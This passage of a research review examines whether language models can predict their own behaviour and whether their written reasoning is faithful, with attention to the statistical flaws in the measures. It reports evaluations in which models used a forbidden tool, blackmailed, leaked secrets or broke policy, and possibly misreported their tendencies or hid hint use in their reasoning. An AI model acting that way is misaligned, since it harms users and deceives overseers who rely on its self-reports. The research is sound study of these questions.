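Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, face this problem with a question of the form "Would this edit to the prompt change your answer?" If a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, always answering no scores 95%. They subtract this baseline from the score without dividing by the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, which gives 0.03 and 0.15 in the example above. With subtraction, the skill score for that model can't exceed 0.05 on this question. Dividing by the gap removes that limit but magnifies noise. With 100 questions and a baseline of 85%, one more correct answer raises the skill score by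 0.07.

Some small and mid-sized models beat their baselines at self-prediction by more than several stronger models did. If stronger models change their answers less often, they may have less room to beat a baseline, which could explain part of the difference. But strong models also make plain mistakes about their own behavior. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly and predicted that adding a misleading fact would not change their answers. When Zeng and colleagues added the fact, GPT-5.5 switched to the same wrong answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten.

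A skill score adjusts for how often a target gives its most common answer, but some prompts also make particular answers easy to guess. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 6 will probably continue with an even number. Binder and colleagues therefore needed a second model that sees the same prompts.

### Separating the predictor from the target

Comparing M1 and M2 on M1's behaviour holds the target fixed, but the two predictors may still differ in ability. A crossed design deals with this by having each model predict both itself and the other. The simplest way to analyse the results is to assume that

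accuracy = predictor's skill + target's predictability + self-advantage

Here "skill" means how good a model is at predicting any target, not the score defined above. The self-advantage applies only when a model predicts itself. Take these invented accuracies:

| Predictor | Predicting model 1 | Predicting model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Model 1 predicts model 2 better than it predicts itself, and even better than model 2 predicts itself. That seems to rule out any self-advantage. But if we add the two self-predictions and subtract the two cross-predictions, each model appears once as predictor and once as target on both sides. The skills and predictabilities cancel, which leaves twice the self-advantage:

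(0.64 + 0.74 − 0.80 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.04

In the same four numbers, model 1 is a better predictor than model 2 by 0.10, and model 2 is easier to predict than model 1 by 0.20. These differences make the small self-advantage hard to see.

For Llama and GPT-4o in Binder and colleagues' experiment, the formula gives (0.485 + 0.494 − 0.366 − 0.318) / 2, or about 0.15. Llama is the better predictor by only 2 percentage points, and GPT-4o is the more predictable target by 3, so differences in capability and predictability explain very little of the result. Binder and colleagues trained each model to predict the other to control for these differences, but they compared the accuracies directly instead of using this formula.

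Detecting the 0.04 in the invented example would take a fairly large test. The margin of error is about ±0.09 with 100 prompts for each of the four accuracies, and about ±0.03 with 1,000. The formula also gives only the average of the two models' self-advantages. It fits any four accuracies exactly, so you can't test its assumptions with only two models. Three models would give nine accuracies for six unknowns, which allows some check of the assumptions.

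The main assumption is additivity, which means a better predictor gains the same number of points on every target. This can't be true near a ceiling, where few points are left to gain.

In a second invented example, there is no self-advantage, and a better predictor and an easier target each multiply the odds of a correct prediction (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by four. The weaker predictor is right 50% of the time on the harder target and 80% on the easier one. The better predictor is right 80% and 94% of the time. If the better predictor is also harder to predict, the formula gives (0.80 + 0.80 − 0.94 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.08, which wrongly indicates a self-advantage. If the better predictor is easier to predict, the formula gives −0.08.

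Using log-odds avoids this error. Self-prediction multiplies the odds of being right by about 1.12 in the first invented example and by about 1.85 for Llama and GPT-4o. The accuracies for Llama and GPT-4o are far from 100%, so the choice of scale hardly affects the conclusion about that pair. When accuracies are near 90% or above, it is worth checking that the self-advantage appears on both scales.

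### Every model is most similar to itself

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a possibility that the crossed design does not rule out. Models may be better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. A model can predict another's answer by starting from its own. This works well if the two usually agree, but otherwise the predictor has to learn all the ways the target differs.

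In the crossed design, the estimated self-advantage includes the effect of similarity between the models. If accuracy rises by b as similarity goes from 0 to 1, and the two models have a similarity of s, the estimate equals the true self-advantage plus b(1 − s). With b = 0.2 and s = 0.5, the estimate would be 0.10 even if the true self-advantage were zero. Separating the two effects requires many models, including some that are nearly identical.

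Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without training them further. Some were versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was how much more probability the model assigned to one sentence than to the other. The prompted measure came from asking the model questions such as which sentence is better English.

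They then correlated each model's prompted preferences with every model's direct preferences, including its own. They used 294 sentence pairs on which some models disagreed, because all models would look alike on easy pairs. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its prompted preferences should correlate more strongly with those probabilities than with the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

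The correlations were low, never above 0.25 even within one model, and they rose with the similarity between the two models. Once Song and colleagues controlled for similarity, they found no extra benefit when the two models were the same. Pairs from the same family and unrelated pairs scored about 0.05 higher, relative to their similarity, than models paired with themselves. A second experiment, on choosing the next word of a text, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct answer that could make all the models agree.

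These results do not refute Binder and colleagues' finding. Song and colleagues did no training, and Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before training. A model can also use its knowledge of English to judge which sentence is better English, without consulting its own probabilities. The study does show that similarity between models can look like self-knowledge, and Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity.

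GPT-4o should resemble GPT-4, from the same developer, more than it resembles Llama. If similarity explained the self-advantage, GPT-4o should trail GPT-4 at predicting GPT-4 by less than it trails Llama at predicting Llama. In the tests with more training data, both gaps were about 13 points, which weakly suggests that similarity is not the explanation. A shared developer is only a rough sign of similarity, though, and a better test would repeat the experiment with two models that differ only in their random starting values.

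*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an interpretation that fits both studies. Models predict themselves better because they have access to the abstractions they have learned, but this does not show that they are aware of their own processing. On this interpretation, similarity partly explains the self-advantage.

### The advantage disappears on more varied behaviour

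Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, repeated the cross-training test on behaviour that an automated investigator had found in realistic conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two parameters to a and b, the error appeared in one of 30. Many such experiments produced claims that a particular prompt edit would change a particular behaviour, each with a record of whether it did.

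Karvonen and colleagues trained two versions each of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge such claims, one on claims about itself (self-trained) and one on claims about the other model (cross-trained). Each version was trained on 23,944 examples, and the cross-trained versions were given the same evidence as the self-trained ones. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims per target, the cross-trained version matched the self-trained one for both targets. All four versions came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and was given only the conversation and the claim.

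This is good evidence against a large self-advantage on these tasks, but with that many claims the test could miss an advantage of three or four points. The choice of claims may also matter, because Karvonen and colleagues filtered out cases in which a model's behaviour changed for no apparent reason, such as a character's name switching from Sarah to Anna after a minor edit. If private knowledge helps anywhere, it may be with such odd habits, which an outsider can't explain. However, they report that their main conclusions hold without the filters.

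The result conflicts with *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), in which Li, Guo and colleagues found a self-advantage with the same pair of models on a narrower task. In that task, a prompt contains a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the right answer, and the model has to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The evidence is mixed even on hints, because Binder and colleagues had found no advantage on related questions with GPT-4o and Llama 70B.

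Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or varied tasks may require more training data. A model may first have to learn the target's general habits, which an outsider can learn equally well, before any private information becomes useful. With a single kind of hint, there is much less to learn. If the need for more data explains the difference, a self-advantage should appear as the training dataset grows.

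Other studies don't settle the matter. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the self-predictions of three families of open models, but tests across models gave no consistent sign that the gains came from privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outsider lacks. In Blandfort and Pawar's study of how often models behave in certain ways, an outside analyst given a model's past record predicted its behaviour better than the model did when given the same record.

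*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports the opposite conclusion. It tested whether a model's explanations of its own behaviour help a separate model predict that behaviour. Self-explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. Some of the benefit may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning, also showed an advantage. However, the comparison models came from different families, so Song and colleagues' objection about similarity applies here too.

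### Predicting from the input alone

The outside predictor can also be a simple classifier that sees only the input. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used such classifiers in *Can LLMs Introspect?* to re-examine studies in which a model has to predict labels that researchers derived from its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it reads.

In one of these studies, Ji-An and colleagues used texts describing everyday actions, some of them unethical. They divided the texts into two groups according to a pattern in the model's hidden states, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new texts. The model did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its hidden states. Singh and colleagues gave the same number of examples to a classifier that used only the average of each text's word embeddings, taken before the model processed them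 further. The classifier typically did as well as the model or better.

In another version of the task, the labels came from a pattern in the hidden states that separated ethical from unethical actions, so a model could find the label by judging the action. Singh and colleagues then shuffled the ethical labels before deriving the pattern. The new labels still depended on hidden states but no longer on ethics, and the models' accuracy fell close to that of always guessing the more common label. The original success therefore did not require access to hidden states. The drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the models lack such access, because an arbitrary pattern may be too hard to learn from a few examples.

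A similar comparison used prompts that contradicted a known fact, such as by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The labels reflected how strongly the model's hidden states favoured the true answer. Gemma 3 27B predicted its own labels correctly 48% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the subject and the false answer ("France" and "Rome" in this example) was right 57% of the time. But the classifier had learned from 450 examples and the model from 30.

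Singh and colleagues argue that even if a model predicts itself better than other models can, this would not show introspection in a strong sense. A model also uses its hidden states to decide whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They would want evidence of a separate process that monitors the model's other computations, which would require studying its internal workings as well as its answers.

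They did not apply their classifiers to Binder and colleagues' task. M2 already plays a similar role there, because it sees the prompt and has learned from M1's answers, but it may not be the best outside predictor. If a simple classifier could predict Llama's behaviour with 45% accuracy, Llama's advantage would shrink from 17 points to less than four.

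## Twelve models describe their own behaviour

Most self-prediction tests so far concerned a single answer to a single prompt. Blandfort and Pawar asked models about their tendencies, such as how often they give in when a user disagrees with them. A developer might want to rely on these self-descriptions where testing is difficult, for example when a model works alone on a long task. That makes sense only if they describe the particular model and not AI assistants in general.

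Six of the study's twelve entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning. Five of the nine evaluations cover knowledge, sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and reward hacking (here, choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points). In the other four, the models act as agents with tools. One tests whether a model under pressure uses a forbidden tool, and another tests whether it blackmails someone, leaks secrets or lets a person die. The last two use a simulated airline help desk, where customers demand things that company policy forbids, and measure how often the model breaks the policy and how often it passes the customer to a human.

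### From a question to a score

The sycophancy evaluation uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects. The model answers a question, and the user then insists that a different option is right. For each subject, Blandfort and Pawar measured how many initially correct answers the model abandoned. They used 34 subjects to choose prompts and settings, and kept the other 23 for final scoring.

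A prediction method must supply a percentage for every subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured percentages. Suppose a model gives in on 10% of algebra questions, 30% of law questions and 50% of ethics questions. Predictions of 0%, 5% and 10% would have a perfect correlation of 1, although they are far too low. Predictions of 0% for all three do not rank the subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar give them a score of zero.

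Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to a user's objections on any subject. When it was shown the exact questions and objections, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its behaviour. The average rate at which other models gave in, which uses no answers from Llama, was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.37.

Blandfort and Pawar tried fifteen methods, which differ in how much information the predictor gets, whom the question is about and how they ask it. The main results, averaged over models and evaluations, are:

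| Prediction method | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, description only | 0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, description only | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, exact test items | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, exact test items | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, exact test items | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

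The most expensive method tested the model on newly written scenarios instead of asking it anything. It averaged only 0.14, but reached 0.56 on the blackmail and leaking scenarios, the best result of any method.

### The same question about AI agents in general

The correlation between models' predictions about themselves and their behaviour was 0.04 when they were given a description and 0.24 when they were shown the exact items. To test whether the exact items had elicited self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar also asked the models what "capable AI agents in general" would do on the same items. These answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well as its answers about itself did (paired difference −0.03, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.03).

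But a description that addresses the model as "you" might lead it to simulate itself even when the final question is about other agents. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person and changed only the subject of the final question. When they tested this version on the six smaller models, asking about the model itself made a difference of 0.01 with a description and −0.01 with the exact items, neither distinguishable from zero.

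Models answer differently when asked about themselves than when asked about agents in general. With the original descriptions, 72% of the smaller models' answers about themselves were exactly zero. When only the final question was changed to ask about agents in general, 49% were. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models respond to "would you" by stating a policy ("I would not") and to the general question by estimating a frequency. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rates 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so they treat it as descriptive.

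A model might still have good reason to give a lower number for itself in some situations. If so, the gap between its two answers should be largest where it really behaves better than other models. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with four versions of the questions and found correlations from −0.03 to 0.05.

On the forbidden-tool test, every model predicted that it would never use the tool. This was correct for three of the twelve entries (GPT-5.5 in both settings and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning), which did not use it in any of the ten test conditions, and wrong for the other nine. Because every model made the same prediction, the predictions don't distinguish the models that used the tool from those that didn't.

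Some models may hide bad behaviour that they could report accurately. Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey technique in which the model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, not which ones. On four evaluations, the correlation was 0.00 (interval −0.09 to 0.10). Simple reluctance to admit to a particular behaviour is therefore an unlikely explanation, but they acknowledge that they can't fully separate a lack of self-knowledge from strategic misreporting.

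### Other models' answers

If a model's answers contain information about that model in particular, they should predict its behaviour better than other models' answers do. Blandfort and Pawar averaged the answers that the other models gave about themselves, and this average predicted the model's behaviour better than its own answers did, at 0.35 against 0.24.

This comparison favours the group, because averaging cancels out some of the individual models' errors. Suppose ten models give answers that each correlate 0.24 with the target's behaviour and 0.5 with one another. Their average would correlate about 0.32 with the target's behaviour, even if no single model predicted the target better than the target predicted itself. Averaging could therefore explain most of the group's lead.

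A fairer test compares each model's answers with its own behaviour and with the behaviour of each other model. This is the crossed design from the Llama and GPT-4o comparison, applied to more models. The mean correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models, a self-advantage of only 0.02. But models that behave alike would show a small difference even if they described their own behaviour accurately, so the interpretation of this result depends on how much their behaviour differs.

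An earlier result from the tuning data shows how this kind of test can mislead. When models saw the exact questions in the knowledge test, their predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with their own accuracy and 0.21 with the accuracy of other named models. However, their predictions about other models matched their own behaviour (0.28) better than the behaviour of the models they were asked about. A model seems to work on a hard question when it reads it, and its own difficulty with the question affects its prediction, whichever model it is asked about. On the final test data, the advantage of own over other behaviour was only 0.03 for this evaluation.

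The outside analyst that beat models at reading their own records raises a similar problem, because it was Claude Sonnet 4, which may simply be a better forecaster. To hold the reader's ability fixed, Blandfort and Pawar had the six smaller models read each other's records as well as their own. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's. This agrees with Karvonen and colleagues, who trained models on each other's behaviour and also found no privileged access.

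### How much is there to know?

The other models' average behaviour was the best predictor overall. Blandfort and Pawar use this average to estimate how much of a model's behaviour is shared with other models, since self-knowledge can only show in the part that isn't shared. They do not treat it as a score that a model with self-knowledge must beat.

This also requires a noise ceiling, the highest correlation to expect even from a perfect predictor. The ceiling is below 1 because chance affects the measured rates. If a model's true rate of giving in is 30%, a measurement from 20 questions will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. If the subjects' true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 68% of the variance in the measured rates reflects real differences between subjects. The ceiling is the square root of this share, or 0.83.

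Blandfort and Pawar estimated a ceiling for each model on each evaluation by simulating repeated measurements. They dropped cases with a ceiling below about 0.71, where less than half of the variance was real. In the remaining cases, self-prediction with the exact items reached a median of 27% of the ceiling, so measurement noise cannot explain most of the shortfall.

Accounting for a ceiling can also show that a correlation is stronger than it looks. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' answers to a questionnaire about traits such as verbosity with human ratings of their responses. For verbosity, the correlation was 0.40, which is 71% of a ceiling of about 0.56. The average correlation over five traits was only 0.09, and four of the five correlations stayed near zero after accounting for the ceiling.

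Let r be the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and c the noise ceiling. The average accounts for a fraction r² of the variance in the measured rates, and c² of that variance is real. The share of real variation that is specific to the model is therefore

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.44, or 0.56. Blandfort and Pawar call this an upper bound because models may be unable to report some of the stable variation. The estimate also depends on which other models are in the pool. Adding models closely related to a given model would probably raise r and lower that model's share.

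On the knowledge test, the share is only about 0.04. Models find the same subjects hard, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge would predict its own accuracy only slightly better than someone who knew the average. The lack of a self-advantage on this test is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge. The test is also limited because a model can predict exactly which answer it will give without knowing whether that answer is correct.

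On the airline policy test, the share is about 0.97. Models break the policy in different situations, so self-knowledge could help a model predict its own behaviour, and a failure to do so is stronger evidence that it lacks that knowledge. Self-prediction reached only 0.11. But the models saw only the start of each conversation, and a long exchange with an insistent customer may be hard to forecast for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Each model also had only seven test conditions, so the correlation for one model has a standard error of about 0.4 if no relation exists.

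Asking about the model itself had its largest lead over asking about agents in general on the two airline scores, at about 0.20 on each. Self-knowledge would produce this pattern if it appeared only where behaviour is specific to the model. The pattern could also be chance, especially since both scores come from the same recorded conversations.

Demographic bias is probably the better test. The share is 0.76, the models see all the relevant material, and each has 33 comparisons to predict. The correlation was 0.26 whether the question concerned the model itself or agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar still had to drop five of the twelve entries because those entries' measured biases were too noisy.

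The best evidence for some self-knowledge is that models' self-predictions with the exact items still correlated with their behaviour after controlling for the other models' average behaviour. The remaining correlation was 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20) and came mostly from demographic bias and sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a good general reading of the items could also produce this correlation, if the other models' average misses something in them.

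### Frontier models and smaller models

Frontier models' self-reports were more accurate than those of smaller models by 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. This interval is too wide to conclude that scale makes no difference to self-knowledge, because it includes improvements of up to 0.17, more than four times the average self-report correlation of 0.04.

To support a claim of equality, a study has to decide in advance how small a difference counts as negligible and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. Blandfort and Pawar had set the limit at 0.05. Before scoring the test data, they had also written down thirteen expected results, including that any frontier advantage in self-report would be below this limit. Nine of the thirteen held, one held partly and three failed, including the one about frontier advantage. They report that comparison as a null result without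 claiming equivalence.

The interval may even be too narrow, because Blandfort and Pawar calculated it by resampling combinations of model and evaluation, and the frontier group contains only three separate base models. Across all twelve entries, knowledge scores and the accuracy of self-reports correlated at 0.48, which would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Blandfort and Pawar say a real trend could plausibly emerge in a larger pool.

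The comparison also uses only four evaluations, covering demographic bias, knowledge, sycophancy and reward hacking. Some frontier models behaved almost identically across the conditions of the agentic tests. In both settings, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took none of the harmful actions in any of the 24 blackmail, leaking and lethal-inaction conditions. When a model's behaviour does not vary, there is no order to predict and the correlation is undefined. A prediction by GPT-5.5 that it would never blackmail anyone would be correct on this test, but the score could not reflect that.

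Frontier models may also have behaved well because they recognised the tests, and the study's controls cannot detect this. Blandfort and Pawar list other limits that affect both groups. All nine evaluations are public, although familiarity with them should have made self-prediction easier. The reasoning models used only a low-effort setting. A single percentage may also leave out conditions that the model could describe, for instance that it would give in only to a user who sounds like an expert.

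Blandfort and Pawar tuned the prompts and settings on the six smaller models, which could have put the frontier models at a disadvantage. To check how much tuning could matter, they picked the best setting for each case with hindsight. This raised self-report correlations by 0.07 on average, but they could measure this gain only on the smaller models.

The control question, which asks about agents in general, helps show whether reasoning improves a model's self-knowledge. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek V4 Pro's item-based predictions of its own behaviour improved by 0.19, but its answers about agents in general improved by 0.28. For GPT-5.5, the gains were 0.06 and 0.26, and for Claude Sonnet 5 both correlations fell slightly. Reasoning seems to help some models work out how an AI system would respond to the items, but not how they differ from other systems.

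### Training changes the behaviour it describes

Models don't seem to know their own tendencies, so Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach them. They measured how often four models answered yes to various kinds of question and trained each model to state its own rates. They then tested each model by asking about its bias towards yes on 40 new categories of question. If a model endorses a behaviour 80% of the time when that means answering yes and 60% when it means answering no, its bias is 20 points.

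Self-prediction improved in all four models, but the training also changed the behaviour that the models had learned to describe. A second round of training on the new behaviour could change it again. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because the description is only right once further training no longer moves the behaviour. They report these results after one round:

| Model | Average change in bias | Correlation with old behaviour | Correlation with new behaviour |
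|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Comparing Qwen's predictions only with the training data would overstate the model's self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama partly describes its behaviour before training, but in these figures its predictions fit its new behaviour much better. They also suggest that the less a model's behaviour changes, the closer its predictions come to the training target. DeepSeek does not fit this pattern, since its behaviour changed least and its predictions matched the target worst.

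The results for Llama resemble those of *Introspective Coupling*, where Qwen3-8B learned to explain its answers while a penalty kept its behaviour close to the original. The behaviour still shifted somewhat, and when the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the behaviour shifted further and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Training on old data can therefore produce accurate descriptions of new behaviour, at least if it doesn't shift too far.

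Training can also make a model easier to predict. After Llama learned to state its rates, the correlation between its self-reports and its demographic bias rose by 0.22. But Llama had also become more typical, so the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's rose by 0.13. Subtracting the second gain from the first, a rough correction, leaves about 0.09 that may be specific to Llama. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama to predict single answers, as Binder and colleagues had done, the same correction removed essentially the whole gain in self-report.

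That training improved the skill it targeted. Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its own answers rose from 46% to 74%, against a baseline of 43%, but its average self-report correlation on the behavioural evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models also became much better at predicting single answers, but none of their self-report correlations rose by more than 0.07.

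Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation. A model's next answer depends on its hidden states, so training can teach the model to report information those states already contain. But the hidden states in any one conversation may not contain the rate at which the model would give in across hundreds of conversations. They propose testing this hypothesis by checking whether a simple classifier can predict a model's rates from its hidden states.

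## Model size and the faithfulness of written reasoning

Models describe their own tendencies poorly when asked, but many also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this reasoning is faithful, meaning it accurately represents how the model reached its answer, people can check it for mistakes or bad intentions. An early and influential study suggested that larger models write less faithful reasoning.

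In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a series of Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They counted how often each model's answers to multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks changed when it reasoned first. If an answer stays the same, the model may have settled on it in advance and written the reasoning to fit.

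The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often on six of the eight benchmarks, and more often than the largest model on seven. Lanham and colleagues concluded that, for a given task, only models of a certain capability "(but no higher)" seem to reason faithfully. Someone who needs a trustworthy explanation might therefore have to choose a weaker model.

They used this measure because it took little compute and ranked the benchmarks in nearly the same order as two more thorough tests, which cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it. But they had run those tests only on the largest model, so the agreement doesn't show that the measure correctly ranks different models on the same task.

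### Accurate models rarely change their answers

If a model is right 90% of the time both with and without reasoning, its two answers must agree on at least 80% of the questions. Even if the 10% it gets wrong without reasoning are entirely different from the 10% it gets wrong with it, the model is right both times on the remaining 80%. In general, if a and b are the two accuracies, the answers agree on at least a + b − 1 of the questions. They also differ on at least |a − b| of the questions, because accuracy can change only if some answers change.

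The table applies the first rule to the accuracies that Lanham and colleagues report for the largest model. The last column shows how often, on average, cutting the reasoning short at various points changed the final answer.

| Benchmark | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Most answers that could change | Average change when cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 100% | 44% |
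| LogiQA | 42% | 43% | 100% | 26% |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 61% | 12% |
| HellaSwag | 71% | 66% | 63% | 12% |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 63% | 78% | 11% |
| OpenBookQA | 82% | 84% | 34% | 7% |
| ARC (Challenge) | 88% | 90% | 22% | 5% |
| ARC (Easy) | 96% | 96% | 8% | 2% |

On ARC (Easy), at most 8% of the answers could have changed, however much the model depended on its reasoning. Except on TruthfulQA, the model appears less faithful on the benchmarks where it is more accurate. Lanham and colleagues noticed part of this pattern and suggested that a model relies more on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it. In their tests on addition problems, answers changed less often for larger models and for easier sums.

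This is a reasonable way to measure whether a model needs its reasoning, but a poor way to measure whether the reasoning is accurate. A model that knows 7 × 8 is 56 can still explain truthfully how it multiplied 7 by 80. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the fact can still be faithful.

The measure is also unreliable for weak models. A model that guesses at random among four options will change its answer 75% of the time, and one that always chooses A will never change it. The first looks very faithful and the second completely unfaithful, although neither uses its reasoning.

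### Favourite letters

Small models are often biased towards particular answer letters. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the experiment with three families of open models. These were Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion) and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion). On ARC (Easy), the smallest Pythia model gave the same answer with and without reasoning on every question, although it was right only 23% of the time. On TruthfulQA it scored 100% without reasoning, because the right answer in the original file is always A. When the researchers shuffled the options, its score fell to 26%.

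The Pythia models produced a V-shaped curve like the one in the original study, but the most faithful model had 1 billion parameters, compared with 13 billion in the original. Larger Llama 2 models were generally less faithful than smaller ones. The FLAN-T5 models showed no clear trend, though this is weak evidence. The published ARC (Easy) results for three of them, of very different sizes, are identical to two decimal places, which looks like an error.

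To correct for favourite letters, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options and measured how often a model chose the same letter as before, without reasoning either time. They then divided the share of unchanged answers by this number:

corrected unfaithfulness = share of answers unchanged by reasoning / share of letters unchanged by shuffling

The correction flattened much of the left side of Pythia's V-shaped curve, so the apparent unfaithfulness of the smallest models came mostly from their bias towards particular answer letters. Across all models and benchmarks, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variance in unfaithfulness before the correction and 74% after it. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubted that the measure is very informative about faithfulness.

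They do not discuss how far the correction itself produces this relation, but it can be derived from their definition. Suppose every question has k options. After a random shuffle, the right answer keeps its old letter 1/k of the time. A model that is always right therefore keeps its letter 1/k of the time, and since reasoning never changes its answer, its corrected score is 1 divided by 1/k, or k. A model that always says A keeps its letter every time and scores 1. With four options:

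| Invented model | Accuracy | Answers unchanged by reasoning | Letters unchanged by shuffling | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 25% | 4 |
| Always says A | 25% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Knows half, guesses the rest | 62.5% | 62.5% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Knows half, says A for the rest | 62.5% | 100% | 62.5% | 1.6 |

In the first four rows, the corrected score is exactly four times the accuracy. In the last row it is lower, but still higher than for a model with chance accuracy. None of these models uses its reasoning, yet the corrected score still ranks the accurate ones as less faithful.

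The published results fit this derivation. Bentham and colleagues plot the letter rates without listing them, and in the plot larger models keep the same letter less often. When the options stayed in the same order with and without reasoning, the smallest Pythia model repeated 99% of its answers on ARC (Easy) and the largest Llama 2 model repeated 91%. If Pythia nearly always keeps its letter and Llama, which is right 93% of the time, keeps it about a quarter of the time, their corrected scores are about 1 and 3.6. The correction would then change Pythia from looking slightly less faithful than Llama to looking far more faithful.

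Bentham and colleagues also changed the order of the options between the runs with and without reasoning, which removes the need to divide. This made the relation with accuracy even stronger (R² = 0.86). If a model answers some questions correctly and either guesses or picks A on the rest, its share of unchanged answers then equals its accuracy. On ARC (Easy), the three Llama 2 models were right 71%, 79% and 91% of the time with reasoning, and their answers stayed the same 67%, 75% and 89% of the time. The match is looser on LogiQA, where the largest Llama was right 39% of the time but repeated its answer 53% of the time, so it must have repeated some wrong answers.

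We should therefore expect either version to correlate strongly with accuracy, whether or not larger models reason less faithfully. The correction helps identify models that always choose the same letter, but it can't separate faithfulness from capability.

### Does the reasoning mention the hint?

Another kind of test inserts a hint into the question and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions using it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, adapted their six kinds of hint to test 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. In one hint, a Stanford professor favours a certain answer; in another, the model itself chose it in an earlier conversation; in a third, it comes from a stolen answer key. The hint always points to a wrong answer.

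Chen and colleagues and Young both report how often a model acknowledges a hint, counting only cases in which the hint influenced its answer. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that Claude acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In Young's study, a case counts only if the model gives a different answer without the hint and switches to the hinted answer with it. This restriction is reasonable because a model that ignores a hint has no influence to acknowledge, but it means that each model's responses determine which questions count toward its score.

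Suppose two models admit using the hint on 20% of the easy questions where they switch and 60% of the hard ones. They are equally honest at each level of difficulty, but the second model is harder to mislead on easy questions:

| Model | Switches on easy questions | Switches on hard questions | Admissions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 | 10 + 30 | 40% |
| Second | 10 | 50 | 2 + 30 | 53% |

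The second model looks 13 points more faithful only because fewer of its counted questions are easy. Giving easy and hard questions equal weight would put both models at 40%. If models admitted using hints more often on easy questions than on hard ones, the second model would look less faithful. Asking more questions of the same kind would not remove the difference. Other exclusions, such as discarding unreadable answers, can cause the same problem.

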